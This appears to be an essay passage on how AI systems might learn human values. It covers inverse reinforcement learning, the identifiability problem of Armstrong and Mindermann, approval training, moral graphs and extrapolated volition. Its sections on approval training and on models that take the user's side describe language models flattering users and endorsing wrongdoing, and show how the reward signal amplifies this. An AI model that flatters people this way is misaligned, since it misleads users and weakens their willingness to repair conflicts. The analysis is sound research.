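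One objection is that people who follow rules can be just as sure of themselves and just as wrong. Himmler praised his men for doing their duty in spite of their feelings. Huck helped Jim by breaking rules against stealing and lying. If he had followed Yudkowsky's advice, he might have distrusted his wish to help and turned Jim in.

Yudkowsky's defenders can reply that the rules should protect people from whoever follows them. A rule against killing for the greater good would have stopped Himmler, who told his doctor that greatness "must step over dead bodies to create new life", and it would not have required Huck to betray anyone. But a strict rule against lying would have required Huck to do so, and choosing between rules takes the same moral judgement that is in doubt. It helps to ask who gains from a rule. Huck had learned that helping a slave escape is theft, which served the slaveholders,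 while a rule against killing for a good cause mainly restrains the person who adopts it.

Bennett's advice to check principles against sympathy can cover some of what rules miss. A person could refuse to hurt someone when a rule forbids it, however much good it seems likely to do, and also hesitate when acting on a principle would mean hurting someone they feel sympathy for. This would have restrained Himmler on both counts and left Huck free to protect Jim. Refusing or hesitating would sometimes be a mistake, as with the mother and the doctor, or in a just war. And these checks would not have stopped Rush, who felt for his patients and knew of no rule against bleeding them. He needed to test his treatment, as Lind did.

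## Learning values from what people do

Someone who watched Benjamin Rush treat yellow fever without knowing what he believed about bleeding might have thought he was trying to kill his patients. A machine that uses inverse reinforcement learning also infers goals from behavior, and it can easily make the same mistake.

### How a machine infers a goal

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, which gives each outcome a numerical value, and a machine learns by trial and error to earn as much reward as it can. In chess, the function can be as simple as 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. It is much harder to write one for scrambling an egg, let alone for looking after a patient. In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell proposed that a machine could instead start with someone's behaviour and look for a reward function that would explain it.

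Economists do something very similar, as Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. For example, economists inferred what Danish drivers want from a car while Denmark had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, then predicted what drivers would do if the tax fell. The largest published use of inverse reinforcement learning that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps. Its developers inferred from 110 million trips how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and improved route quality by 16% to 24%.

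Other researchers try to learn something closer to moral values. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2025) sorts train travellers into groups with different priorities, based on the journeys they said they preferred. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) uses examples of expert answers to derive a reward for training language models.

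An explanation of someone's behaviour has three parts in this research. The reward function describes what the person values, their beliefs describe what they expect each action to lead to, and a rule of choice turns the two into actions. Most methods use a rule called softmax. When there are two options, it gives the probability of choosing the first as

1/(1 + exp(−bU))

Here U is how much better the first option looks than the second, given the person's own values and beliefs, and b is how reliably they choose the option that looks better. They are equally likely to choose either option if b is zero, and nearly always choose the better-looking one if b is large. Economists use the same formula but assume that people always choose what is best for them, and that their choices look random only because observers cannot see all their reasons.

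The assumption that b is positive is formally similar to the guise of the good. Under this assumption, people tend to do what looks good to them, so a machine can infer from their choices what looks good to them. Raz reasoned in much the same way about the man who slapped his bathwater.

Raz assumes only that people see some good in what they do, while softmax assumes that they usually choose the option in which they see more good. If a smoker lights a cigarette against her own judgement, the machine has to treat this as a random slip. If she does it twenty times a day, the machine will infer that she values smoking above her health. The problem is worse with the philosopher who lay in bed desperately wanting to get up. On such a morning b is close to zero, and a machine that assumed a higher b would infer that the philosopher valued lying in bed more than getting up.

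### The healer and the poisoner

Suppose a physician has to decide whether to bleed a patient, and believes that bleeding will cure with probability p and kill otherwise. Let v be the value the physician sets on recovery, with death counting as −v and leaving the patient alone counting as zero. Bleeding then looks better than doing nothing by

U = pv − (1 − p)v = v(2p − 1)

The table applies the softmax rule to three physicians.

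| Physician | v | b | Bleeds if p = 0.8 | Bleeds if p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healer | 1 | 5 | 95% | 5% |
| Poisoner | −1 | 5 | 5% | 95% |
| Contrary physician | −1 | −5 | 95% | 5% |

The healer wants patients to live and thinks that bleeding usually cures them (p = 0.8). The poisoner wants them dead and thinks that bleeding usually kills them (p = 0.2). For both, U is 0.6, so both bleed their patients 95% of the time, and nobody could use their case notes to tell which is which.

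If someone then convinces the healer that bleeding cures only one patient in five, the healer bleeds only 5% of the time, while the poisoner, who believed this all along, still bleeds 95% of the time. Correcting people's beliefs can therefore separate those who mean well from those who don't. This is why it seems fair to judge Rush by what he would have done had he known what yellow fever was.

The contrary physician also wants patients dead, but his b is negative, so he tends to choose whichever option looks worse to him. He bleeds patients when he thinks bleeding cures, though he dislikes the idea, and holds back when he thinks it kills, though he would love to do it. Whatever he believes about bleeding, he behaves like the healer, because b and v affect behaviour only through their product, and −5 × −1 is the same as 5 × 1. We therefore can't tell the two apart by watching him treat more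 patients or by changing what he believes about bleeding.

The same problem arises with a less bizarre pair. A physician with v = 0.5 and b = 10 behaves exactly like the healer, so we cannot tell from behaviour whether someone cares a great deal and chooses carelessly, or cares less and chooses carefully. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people travel, mentions this trade-off between the size of rewards and the amount of noise. The trade-off matters little for predicting what one person will do, but it matters more when a machine has to weigh one person's wishes against another's.

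Nobody has met the contrary physician. We dismiss him because we already assume that people tend to do what looks good to them, which we didn't learn by watching him.

### Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that the difficulty is general. They use the term *planner* for whatever turns a person's reward function into behaviour, including all the person's biases. They imagine a machine that already knows exactly what the person would do in every situation. They proved that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function.

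The proof takes one line, because we can always choose a planner that ignores the reward function and produces the observed behaviour. A physician with such a planner would treat patients the same way whether he wanted them to live or die. Behaviour alone therefore can't rule out any reward function. A machine that acts on its best guess takes a real risk, since whatever it does, some reward function makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

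Scientists prefer simple theories when many fit the same data, but that preference does not rule out absurd explanations of a person's behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann measured the complexity of an explanation as the length of the shortest computer program that could generate it. Any explanation has to reproduce the person's behaviour, so its program cannot be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself. Three absurd explanations come close to that minimum. In the first, the person values nothing and simply behaves this way. In the second, the person values doing exactly what they do at each moment, and always does what they value most. In the third, the person values everything except what they do, and always does what they value least.

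The middle explanation resembles the empty version of the guise of the good, in which whatever people feel like doing counts as looking good to them. A machine that preferred simple explanations could adopt the middle explanation and conclude that Rush wanted to draw blood and made no mistakes.

A realistic explanation is probably longer, because it has to separate what people value from the many ways they go wrong. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for things, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic explanation would have to include such details. Armstrong and Mindermann admit that this part of their case is a conjecture, but they support it by pointing out that people from different cultures disagree about what is rational, and that one person's view of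 it may change from day to day.

The contrary physician is a problem even if the conjecture is false. We can turn any realistic explanation into one of his kind by reversing the reward function and the planner, which takes only a few more instructions. Suppose these add four bits, and each bit halves the probability we give an explanation at the start. The contrary physician then begins one-sixteenth as likely as the healer, and observation can't change that ratio because, as *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out, evidence never changes the relative probability of two theories that make the same predictions. We can use either theory for prediction, but a machine built to help the physician has to choose, since it should save his patients under one explanation and kill them under the other.

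The length of a program also depends on the language it is written in. Somebody could design a language in which the realistic explanation takes a single character, but only if they already knew the explanation.

Armstrong and Mindermann present their result as a case of David Hume's point that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is. This seems slightly off, because what a person wants is a fact about that person. The theorem concerns only behaviour, and someone who could look inside the contrary physician's head might find a wish for the patient's death and some process that thwarts it. But they would first have to decide which brain states are wishes. If they decided by checking which states lead people to act, they would again be assuming that people tend to do what they want.

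### Assuming that people are roughly rational

Armstrong and Mindermann still have hope for learning what people want. People judge each other's wishes and mistakes every day, and often agree, so they must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions* and hope that a few weak ones will be enough. The assumption that b is positive is a good candidate. It rules out the contrary physician, still allows evidence to distinguish the healer from the poisoner, and is probably true of most people most of the time.

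In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) make the modest assumption that somebody can state, for each person the machine watches, a limit on how far that person's behaviour falls short of the best possible. The machine then keeps every reward function on which nobody exceeds their limit. Watching another person can rule out more reward functions but never add any. If the people are varied enough, the machine can work out which reward functions ideal behaviour would maximise, even though nobody it watched came close to behaving ideally.

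With p at 0.8, the healer passes up a gain of 0.6 about 5% of the time, losing 0.03 on average. The contrary physician takes a loss of 0.6 about 95% of the time, losing 0.57 on average. A limit of 0.1 would therefore exclude the contrary physician.

But Kim and colleagues measure the shortfall against what actions actually lead to, regardless of what the person expects. If bleeding cures only one patient in five, a healer who thinks it cures four in five falls short by 0.57, while somebody with the same case notes who wanted the patients dead would fall short by only 0.03. With a limit of 0.1, the machine would conclude that a sincere but mistaken doctor wanted the patients dead. Kim and colleagues prove their guarantees on the assumption that no limit excludes the true goal. A careful designer would therefore have to set Rush's limit very high, and the machine would then learn little from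 him.

Economists take a similar risk when they assume rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the real probabilities. They need some restriction of this kind. For a person who can be in ten situations with two options in each, Rawat and Rust count 10 numbers in a complete record of behaviour and 211 unknowns in an explanation based on rewards, beliefs and patience. Rational expectations fills in most of the unknowns. The assumption may be reasonable for a driver who takes the same road every morning, but it leads to the wrong answer for a doctor in an epidemic he doesn't understand.

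Researchers can also assume people's values and infer their beliefs. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players, who presumably want to win, so the researchers could use where the players served to infer what they believed about their chances.

A related reply is that machines could learn what people's biases are. The method in *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) trains a machine on people's behaviour in tasks where researchers know their goals. The machine learns how behaviour relates to goals, then uses this to infer goals that are unknown. For example, if physicians who play cards for money mostly make the moves that win, the machine can infer that they usually pursue what they value, and predict that they will do the same when treating patients.

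This is more promising than trying to infer everything at once, but it relies on two assumptions. The first is that someone has correctly identified people's goals in the training tasks. Assuming that card players want to win money, for example, would be wrong for a father who lets his daughter win. The second is that people make similar mistakes in the training tasks and in the tasks where their goals are unknown. A doctor may calmly fold a bad hand at cards but cling to a bad cure that made him famous.

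### Taking circumstances and habits for values

Steinhardt and Evans describe how reasonable but slightly wrong assumptions about people can lead to large mistakes about their values. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, a machine that assumes they knew it was closed will infer that they wanted a walk. Someone who takes a drug that doesn't work may believe that it works, may have picked up the wrong bottle, or may want the side effects, and each explanation implies something different about what they value. People also sometimes choose not to know something, like the players who never clicked the button to see a stranger's payment. A machine that treated them as merely uninformed would overestimate their kindness.

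Steinhardt and Evans also simulated a woman, Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task. A fully rational person would do it on the first day or not at all, but Alice leaves it until the last. They compared two models of her. The first treated her as rational apart from random slips. After she had put the task off for six days, it assigned a very high probability to her not caring about it. The second model, which allowed that she might give too much weight to the present, never assigned a high probability to her not caring.

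A more flexible model is not always enough, because people disagree about what counts as a bias. In Davey's *Cognitive Biases and AI Value Alignment* (2018), Evans imagines someone who has promised to clean the house and goes to a party instead. This could be weakness of will, or the person could value living for the moment, and even they may not know which.

A machine that mistakes a person's bias for a value will help them act on the bias. It might help Alice find pleasant ways to avoid her work, for example. But a machine that learns which of her habits are biases, so that it can correct for them, could also exploit them. A sales program that has learned only what its customers value has to offer them something of value. Once it has also learned their weaknesses, it can take their money and give them nothing worth having.

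A machine can predict behaviour without error and still get the values wrong. If someone spends 99 days on dull work to achieve something on the hundredth, a machine that assumes they enjoy dull work will predict their behaviour correctly 99% of the time. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows how badly this can turn out. In a version of its example with numbers added, a machine waits an average of 100 steps for an opportunity, takes an unpleasant step with a reward of −1, then receives a reward of 20 and starts waiting again. Its net reward is 19 every 102 steps on average.

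Now suppose the machine has watched people willingly take the unpleasant step and inferred that the step is worth 1 in itself. By its estimate, staying on that step forever earns 1 each time, while going on to the prize earns only 21 every 102 steps. So it stays, which is the worst it could do by the standards of the people it learned from. Marklund and colleagues prove that a common way of learning rewards leads to this mistake when people choose partly because of what will follow. Rush bled people for the sake of what would follow. A machine that inferred he valued bleeding even a little for its own sake might go on bleeding patients who had already recovered.

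### Changing the situation

Even with the right assumption about how people choose and accurate information about their beliefs, a machine cannot fully recover their rewards by watching them in one setting. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), this limit comes from the model, not the method of estimation. Suppose a machine infers that drivers gain ten points of reward for turning onto a motorway and lose ten for turning off. Drivers who get on have to get off, so the points cancel and the machine predicts every journey correctly. If roadworks then divert the entrance back to the street it came from, drivers could gain the ten points repeatedly without losing any, so the machine would predict that they keep circling.

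Watching the same people in different settings can fix this. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that two settings are enough to determine the rewards, apart from a constant, if actions have sufficiently different consequences in each setting. The proof assumes that people choose by a particular rule, so it does not help with the contrary physician.

Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, ask when an observer can tell that someone has a distorted view of results. Their observer sees which options a person picks but not how they turn out. For example, a doctor might notice every recovery but also mistake half of his failures for recoveries. If his remedy cures 20% of patients, he will think it cures 60%, because half of the other 80% look cured to him. He therefore acts exactly like a doctor who judges results correctly and whose remedy cures 60%. Biechy and colleagues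 prove that an observer who sees only the choices can do no better than guess which doctor this is, however long they watch. An observer who could also see how many patients actually recovered would have a better chance.

Confirmation bias works differently, because people who have it discount failures more the surer they are. Biechy and colleagues show that such a person may settle on an inferior option and never leave it. It is an open question whether an observer could detect the bias just by watching, but an experiment can reveal it. The observer makes the favoured option fail several times in a row. A clear-sighted person gives up on it, while a person with strong confirmation bias hardly notices. The experiment should be run in a simulated ward, not on real patients. It doesn't detect every distortion. For example, a doctor who sees his failures clearly but overlooks some of his successes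 reacts to a run of failures as anyone would.

This limits how well correcting beliefs can separate the healer from the poisoner, because showing the healer the evidence may not change the healer's mind. A healer who explains away every death will still think that bleeding usually works, and will still bleed patients 95% of the time. If a machine showed both physicians the same results, they would still behave the same way, and the machine might classify both as poisoners.

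### Whether a machine that watches bad people turns bad

*Help Understanding Preferences And Evil*, a post by a retired man who writes science fiction about robots, raises a different worry, that a machine that learns from people's behaviour may learn to lie, steal and cheat as they do. The worry is justified for imitation learning, in which a machine copies what people do. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers the goal behind the behaviour, and a reply to the post points out that people usually lie and steal to get something else. If a cashier robs the till to pay for her son's medicine, a machine that infers why will learn that she wants him to be well, and could then help her get the medicine honestly.

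Russell, the best-known advocate of building machines that learn what people prefer, answers that such a machine learns to predict people's preferences but does not adopt them as its own. A detective can work out why a man killed his brother without wanting to kill anybody. This seems right about the cashier, provided the machine can tell her ends from her means. If it took stealing to be one of her ends, it might help her steal.

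What a machine learns also depends on its assumptions about why people act. In the discussion of *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process* (2016), Stuart Armstrong imagines someone who is threatened with a gun and ordered to say that they are perfectly happy. A machine that assumes people are always rational and sincere will conclude that this person loves being threatened. Such a machine would be dangerous even though it has not turned bad.

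### Preferences for other people's suffering

Russell's reply is weaker when the goal behind the behaviour is itself cruel. The post quotes three principles from his book *Human Compatible*: the machine's only objective is to realize human preferences as far as possible, it is uncertain at first what they are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. A machine built on these principles would not enjoy anyone's pain, but it would try to give people what they prefer, and some people prefer that others suffer. It would hand the poisoner the arsenic if he were the only person it served.

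A machine that served everybody would also count the preferences of the patients, who want to live, and these would usually outweigh the poisoner's. But a victim's preferences might not outweigh those of a crowd. If a thousand spectators would each gain 1 from watching a man tortured, and he would lose 500, a machine that added up the gains and losses would arrange the torture. The machine would also need a common scale for different people's preferences. Behaviour doesn't provide one, because someone who cares a lot but chooses carelessly can behave the same way as someone who cares less but chooses carefully.

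The economist John Harsanyi was a utilitarian, so he thought that morality requires us to satisfy people's preferences impartially. But he proposed leaving out antisocial preferences, such as those from sadism, envy, resentment or malice. He argued that we take other people's preferences into account out of goodwill towards them, and that goodwill towards one person cannot oblige us to help that person hurt another. Under his proposal, the spectators' pleasure is not counted, so the machine leaves the man alone.

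A machine could follow Harsanyi's rule only if it could recognise antisocial preferences, which raises the problem of the healer and the poisoner again. A farmer who outbids his neighbour for a field may want the field itself, or may want to keep it from his neighbour. Watching what he does with the field afterwards would help, but he may plant wheat in either case.

The rule is also hard to apply when people want others to suffer for moral reasons, as Fiske and Rai think they often do. A woman who wants her daughter's murderer to suffer may be asking for what she considers justice. A machine that discounted her wish would overrule a sincere moral view that many people share. If it counted her wish because she sincerely thought it right, it would need some other reason to discount the wish of a man who kills his sister for the family's honour.

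People's own opinions about their preferences might settle some of these cases. The AI researcher Paul Christiano discussed the matter with Russell and later described his impression in a comment on Armstrong's post. He thought Russell wanted machines to learn how people think moral questions should be settled, and then settle them that way, but said he might have misunderstood. A man who is ashamed of enjoying other people's pain would presumably want a machine to ignore that enjoyment. But Jonathan Edwards was not ashamed to think that the saints would rejoice at the sight of the damned, and he had considered the question carefully. Anyone who wants the machine to disregard preferences like his will have to make that moral judgement themselves, because the machine cannot learn it by watching him.

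## Learning values from what people say, and from what they would say on reflection

People can tell a machine what they value, so it does not have to infer their values from behaviour alone. Rush's letters explain why he bled his patients better than his case notes do. But Huck would have said that helping Jim was wrong, and a machine that believed him would have called the slave-hunters back to capture Jim. What people say is most useful if it roughly matches what they choose.

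### What people say they value and what they choose

Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, compared the two in people and in language models. They used the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values, which include security, tradition, power and benevolence. Participants read 40 short portraits of people and rated how much they resembled each one, which gave them a score for every value. They then read more than a hundred dilemmas from Reddit and picked one of four responses to each dilemma, each expressing a different value.

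In one dilemma, a woman's former partner wants to take their three-year-old son to his new girlfriend's house, where there will be a bouncy castle. The woman says they had agreed to discuss such introductions first. She could insist on being consulted in future, propose a meeting to clarify the agreement, focus on how much her son will enjoy himself, or remind the father of the family traditions they both agreed to uphold. The language models GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5 wrote the responses. Two experts checked a sample of 50 questions and correctly picked out the response that expressed a given value 91.3% of the time.

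Huang and colleagues recruited 55 people born and living in the United States, and kept the 47 who passed enough attention checks. They also gave both tests to ten models: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen-2.5-72B, DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2, Seed 1.6 and GLM-4.5. The correlation between a value's questionnaire score and how often its responses were chosen was 0.41 for people and 0.32 for the models.

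The researchers seem to have calculated these correlations from group averages, so each one depends on only ten pairs of numbers, one pair for each value. If we treat the ten values as a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the human correlation runs from about −0.30 to 0.83, so we can't conclude that people are more consistent than models. The averages also don't show how well one person's stated values predict that person's choices.

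A low correlation also doesn't necessarily mean that people misdescribe themselves. A man who cares deeply about tradition may still see that lecturing his former partner about family traditions won't help. The average choices of people and models had a correlation of 0.99, and any two models agreed at least that closely. Some responses were probably just better advice than others, whatever the person choosing them valued. Individual people differed much more, but some of that was inconsistency, since they gave the same answer to a repeated dilemma only 69% of the time.

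The bigger limitation is that all the choices were hypothetical. Nobody actually had to telephone the father, although Huang and colleagues call these choices "enacted" values. The professors overestimated how often they answered students' e-mails, which suggests that the gap between what people say and what they do can be larger than this experiment could detect.

In a second experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen-2.5 and DeepSeek-V3 picked the response that best fitted a named value 88.7% of the time, so understanding the values was not their main difficulty. They did slightly worse when told to answer as a person who held that value, by at most 6.6 percentage points, for Gemini. But a model that can recognize a tradition-minded response still has to interpret a man who says that tradition matters most to him and rarely acts on it. He may be failing to live up to an ideal, or he may just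 like to think of himself as traditional.

### Training on approval

AI companies already train models on simple statements about which of two replies a person prefers. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) describes the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. People, usually paid contractors, compare replies to the same request. A second model, called a reward model, learns to predict their judgements and scores each reply. The company then trains the language model to produce replies that score highly.

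Reward models commonly use the same softmax rule as inverse reinforcement learning, with b set to 1 and U as the difference between the two replies' scores.

Suppose a man describes a quarrel with his sister. The honest reply is that he owes her an apology, and the flattering reply is that he did nothing wrong. The honest reply is more useful, worth 2 points to the flattering reply's 1, but raters in his position give an extra 1.5 points to a reply that takes their side. The flattering reply then scores 2.5 and wins 62% of the comparisons. The reward model learns that the flattering reply is half a point better. It is trained only on the raters' choices, which don't show that the half-point comes from flattery.

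Training can then exaggerate the preference. Companies usually penalise the language model for moving too far from its original behaviour. If the model originally gave both replies equally often, training with the standard penalty of strength k gives odds of exp(0.5/k) for a flattering reply. With k at 0.1, the trained model flatters the man more than 99% of the time, although raters preferred flattery only about three times in five.

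The raters don't have to want flattery for this to happen. Most people think they are good, so a man who is sure he treated his sister fairly will sincerely think an honest reply that says otherwise is mistaken. Asking him to rate more carefully wouldn't help much. A contractor judging a stranger's quarrel has less at stake, but companies also use ratings from the people who asked the questions. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after users complained that it flattered them too much. The company later said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this may have weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check.

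### Models that take the user's side

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how often models endorse what users say they have done. According to the 2025 preprint, they tested 11 models between March and August 2025: GPT-5, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen2.5-7B, three Llama models and two Mistral models. Companies have since released newer models, which may behave differently.

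On questions asking for general advice, people endorsed what the user had done or planned to do 39% of the time. The models' rate was 48% higher on average, which seems to mean 48 percentage points. These rates count only the replies that clearly endorsed or clearly opposed the action, which for a typical model were 885 of 3,027. Cheng and colleagues found the same pattern when they included the other replies.

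They also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. They chose only posts where the forum had decided that the writer was in the wrong. The models sided with the writer 51% of the time. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes a case where someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human answer was that visitors to a park without bins are expected to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the writer's intention to clean up "commendable" and the lack of bins unfortunate.

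The 51% is weaker evidence of flattery than it looks, because a model that guessed at random would also have sided with about half the writers. The general advice questions provide better evidence, because the models' answers to them leaned much further towards the user than people's did.

Cheng and colleagues then tested how such replies affect people. In two experiments, 1,605 people imagined being the person at fault in a dispute from the forum and read a reply that either took their side or didn't. In a third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o for eight rounds. Everyone rated how far they were in the right and how willing they were to apologise, do something to make things better, or change something about themselves.

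| | Imagined disputes | Real conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in being in the right (scale of 1 to 7) | 1.5 to 2.0 points higher | 1.0 points higher |
| Willingness to repair the conflict (scale of 1 to 7) | 1.0 to 1.5 points lower | 0.5 points lower |

The table compares people who got flattering replies with people who got critical ones. When people wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% apologised or admitted fault after a critical reply and 50% after a flattering one. Yet people rated the flattering replies as better and were more willing to consult the same source again. In the two experiments that compared trust in the AI model, people trusted the flattering version 6% to 9% more. Flattery affected participants' judgement of the dispute just as much when they were told that a human had written the replies.

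These experiments had no neutral adviser. The researchers instructed the critical version of GPT-4o to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", whatever the user told it. Some of the difference may therefore come from people giving in to unfair criticism. In the real conflicts, nobody knew who was at fault, and a participant who had done nothing wrong was right not to apologise. The researchers measured what people intended just after the conversation, and didn't check whether anyone made up with a friend.

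Even so, the ratings are a problem for training on approval. Participants who imagined themselves in a dispute had no past conduct of their own to defend, but they still preferred the reply that took their side. A company might therefore get flattering models even from contractors who rate strangers' conversations with a machine, as long as the contractors see the quarrel from the position of the person describing it. Cheng and colleagues found that flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view.

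### Collecting considered values

Some researchers try to ask people better questions about their values. Klingefjord and colleagues define values as criteria that people use in making choices and that are "not merely instrumental". A woman choosing a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend needs one that is open, but she may also want one where they can talk intimately. Only the second criterion reflects what she cherishes.

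They tested this with 500 Americans, chosen to be representative in age, sex and politics. Each participant picked one of three questions that someone might put to a chatbot: a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what to do, a parent asks about a son who won't do his homework, or someone asks what weapons the rioters of 6 January used. GPT-4 interviewed each participant about what the chatbot should consider in its answer. When people offered slogans, it asked about choices they had made and what they had paid attention to. Even people who began with "Abortion is murder" could end up with something more specific, such as helping the girl find people in her life with more experience. GPT-4 then turned the answers into a card describing the value, and 97% of participants reached this stage.

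Participants then read short stories about someone who moves from one of these values to another, and said whether the person had become wiser. If most people agreed, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second. The result, which they call a *moral graph*, had 85 values and 100 arrows. To find the best values for a situation, they used PageRank, the method Google developed for ranking web pages. A value ranks highly if many arrows lead to it, especially from other highly ranked values.

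This lets a minority with relevant experience influence the result. Among women who had considered an abortion, the most common value was "Informed Autonomy". As more participants voted, it rose to the top under PageRank but slipped slightly in a simple vote count. Afterwards, 89% of participants thought their own value's final position was fair, and people whose first answers were slogans felt as well represented as everyone else.

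However, GPT-4 wrote the stories to make each change look like a gain in wisdom, so participants may partly have been agreeing with a well-told story. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge this risk. Showing other people the reverse story, in which someone moves from the supposedly wiser value to the other one, would help test this. The researchers had also not yet trained a model on the graph, so we don't know whether such a model would give better advice.

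The interview may also avoid some disagreements instead of resolving them. Two people can agree that a frightened girl needs a kind and patient listener while still disagreeing about whether abortion is murder. That agreement may be enough to guide a chatbot, but it would not be enough for a machine that had to decide whether an abortion clinic should open.

The format also wouldn't keep out a sincere but terrible value. Himmler admired men who could feel pity and overcome it. An interviewer could have turned that into a card called "Steadfastness", about noticing when I am tempted to neglect my duty out of pity. Himmler would have said that this was part of living well, and not just a means to something else. Other participants would have had to vote the card down, and a panel of SS officers might have ranked it first.

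In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) develop the idea into what they call thick models of value. They object that a ranking of preferences contains no reasons. If a society gives up slavery, for example, a list of its preferences before and after shows only that people changed their minds, as they might about a matter of taste. A thick model would also record why people hold a value, how it relates to their other values, and what would count as an improvement on it. They compare such a model to a grammar, which restricts how people can form sentences without telling them what to say.

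The comparison understates how much judgement such a model involves. For example, Edelman and colleagues would leave out acquiring wealth as a criterion because it is only a means to something else. A miser, who values wealth for itself, would disagree. Edelman and colleagues are probably right, but leaving wealth out is a judgement about what is worth wanting. They also say that the approach is still mostly theoretical and has few implementations.

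### Norms for a role

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) proposes a narrower aim. A machine doing a job for one person should follow the standards appropriate to that job, and a general-purpose assistant should follow the ideal of a good assistant. On this view, raters' preferences are only data from which the machine can learn those standards approximately.

This gives designers a reason to correct for flattery. If the aim is to satisfy raters, the 1.5 points they give a reply for taking their side count as much as the points they give for usefulness. But most people would agree that a good adviser tells clients when they are wrong, so those points are an error in the data if the aim is to be a good adviser. The man who quarrelled with his sister could accept that standard too, even though he dislikes the reply.

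The proposal is practical because people often agree more about what a doctor or a teacher should do than about what is good in general. But the standards of a role can be mistaken. A machine that learned the role of a doctor in Philadelphia in October 1793 would have bled its patients. A plantation overseer also had a role with recognised standards, and someone has to decide that no machine should fill that role.

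### What people would want if they knew more

In cases like Rush's, it seems better to ask what people would say if they knew the facts. Philosophers developed this idea in what they call ideal-adviser theories, before anyone proposed it for machines. In 1986, Peter Railton described Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie doesn't realise that he is dehydrated, and that milk would make him feel worse while clear fluids would help. Railton imagines a second Lonnie, who knows everything relevant about the first one's body and circumstances, and asks what the second would want the first to want. The second Lonnie would choose clear fluids, which are therefore good for the first whether or not he ever feels like drinking them.

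Railton asks what the adviser wants for the person he is advising, since the adviser's own needs may differ. A fully informed Rush would not need a book about mosquitoes, but he would want the actual Rush to read one.

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Yudkowsky proposed something similar as a goal for a very powerful machine. He begins with a person who has to choose between two boxes and wants the one with a diamond in it. The person guesses box A, but the diamond is in box B. In a sense, the person wants box B, and Yudkowsky thinks a helpful machine should act on that sense. For humanity as a whole, he proposed that the machine work out what we would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. It should act where those wishes agree and hold back where they conflict. It should also extrapolate people's wishes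 in the way they would want.

The best argument for this proposal is that much harm depends on errors of fact. People who burned witches thought that their neighbours had killed children and cattle by magic. If they had known that nobody can do this, most of them would have had no reason to burn anyone. Rush would probably have stopped bleeding his patients if he had known that it harmed them. A machine that served people's current wishes would have helped the witch-hunters, even if it had asked them what they valued.

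The proposal also deals with flattery better than approval training does. A better-informed version of the man who quarrelled with his sister would have heard her side and would know how often people misjudge their own part in a quarrel. He might well prefer the honest reply. A machine could also take into account many other facts about ourselves that we would rather not hear.

Klingefjord and colleagues object that it is unclear how a machine would work out what we would want. They think this approach treats people as black boxes, whereas anyone can inspect a moral graph and trace its values to the people who gave them. A machine also has to know what someone values now before it can work out what they would value later, which brings back the problem of the healer and the poisoner.

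Edelman and colleagues add that someone has to decide what "full information" means. Knowing a fact is different from fully appreciating it, and people can't fully appreciate everything at once. In 1995, the philosopher Connie Rosati argued that no one could appreciate all the lives they might lead from a single point of view, because what people can appreciate depends on what they are like. A woman who has spent years in a convent may no longer be able to see what she would have loved about the army, and the reverse might be true if she had joined the army first. In that case, the two versions of her would be fully informed advisers who give different advice.

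### Where reflection starts

Suppose, though, that two people know the same facts and see them equally vividly. They may still reach different conclusions if they begin with different values. Imagine two judges deciding how to treat a murderer. Each gives some weight to pity and the rest to retribution. They think the matter over in rounds, and in each round the consideration they already find stronger makes the other look more like a mistake. If w is the weight on pity, suppose that after each round it becomes

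w²/(w² + (1 − w)²)

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First judge's weight on pity | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Second judge's weight on pity | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.00 |

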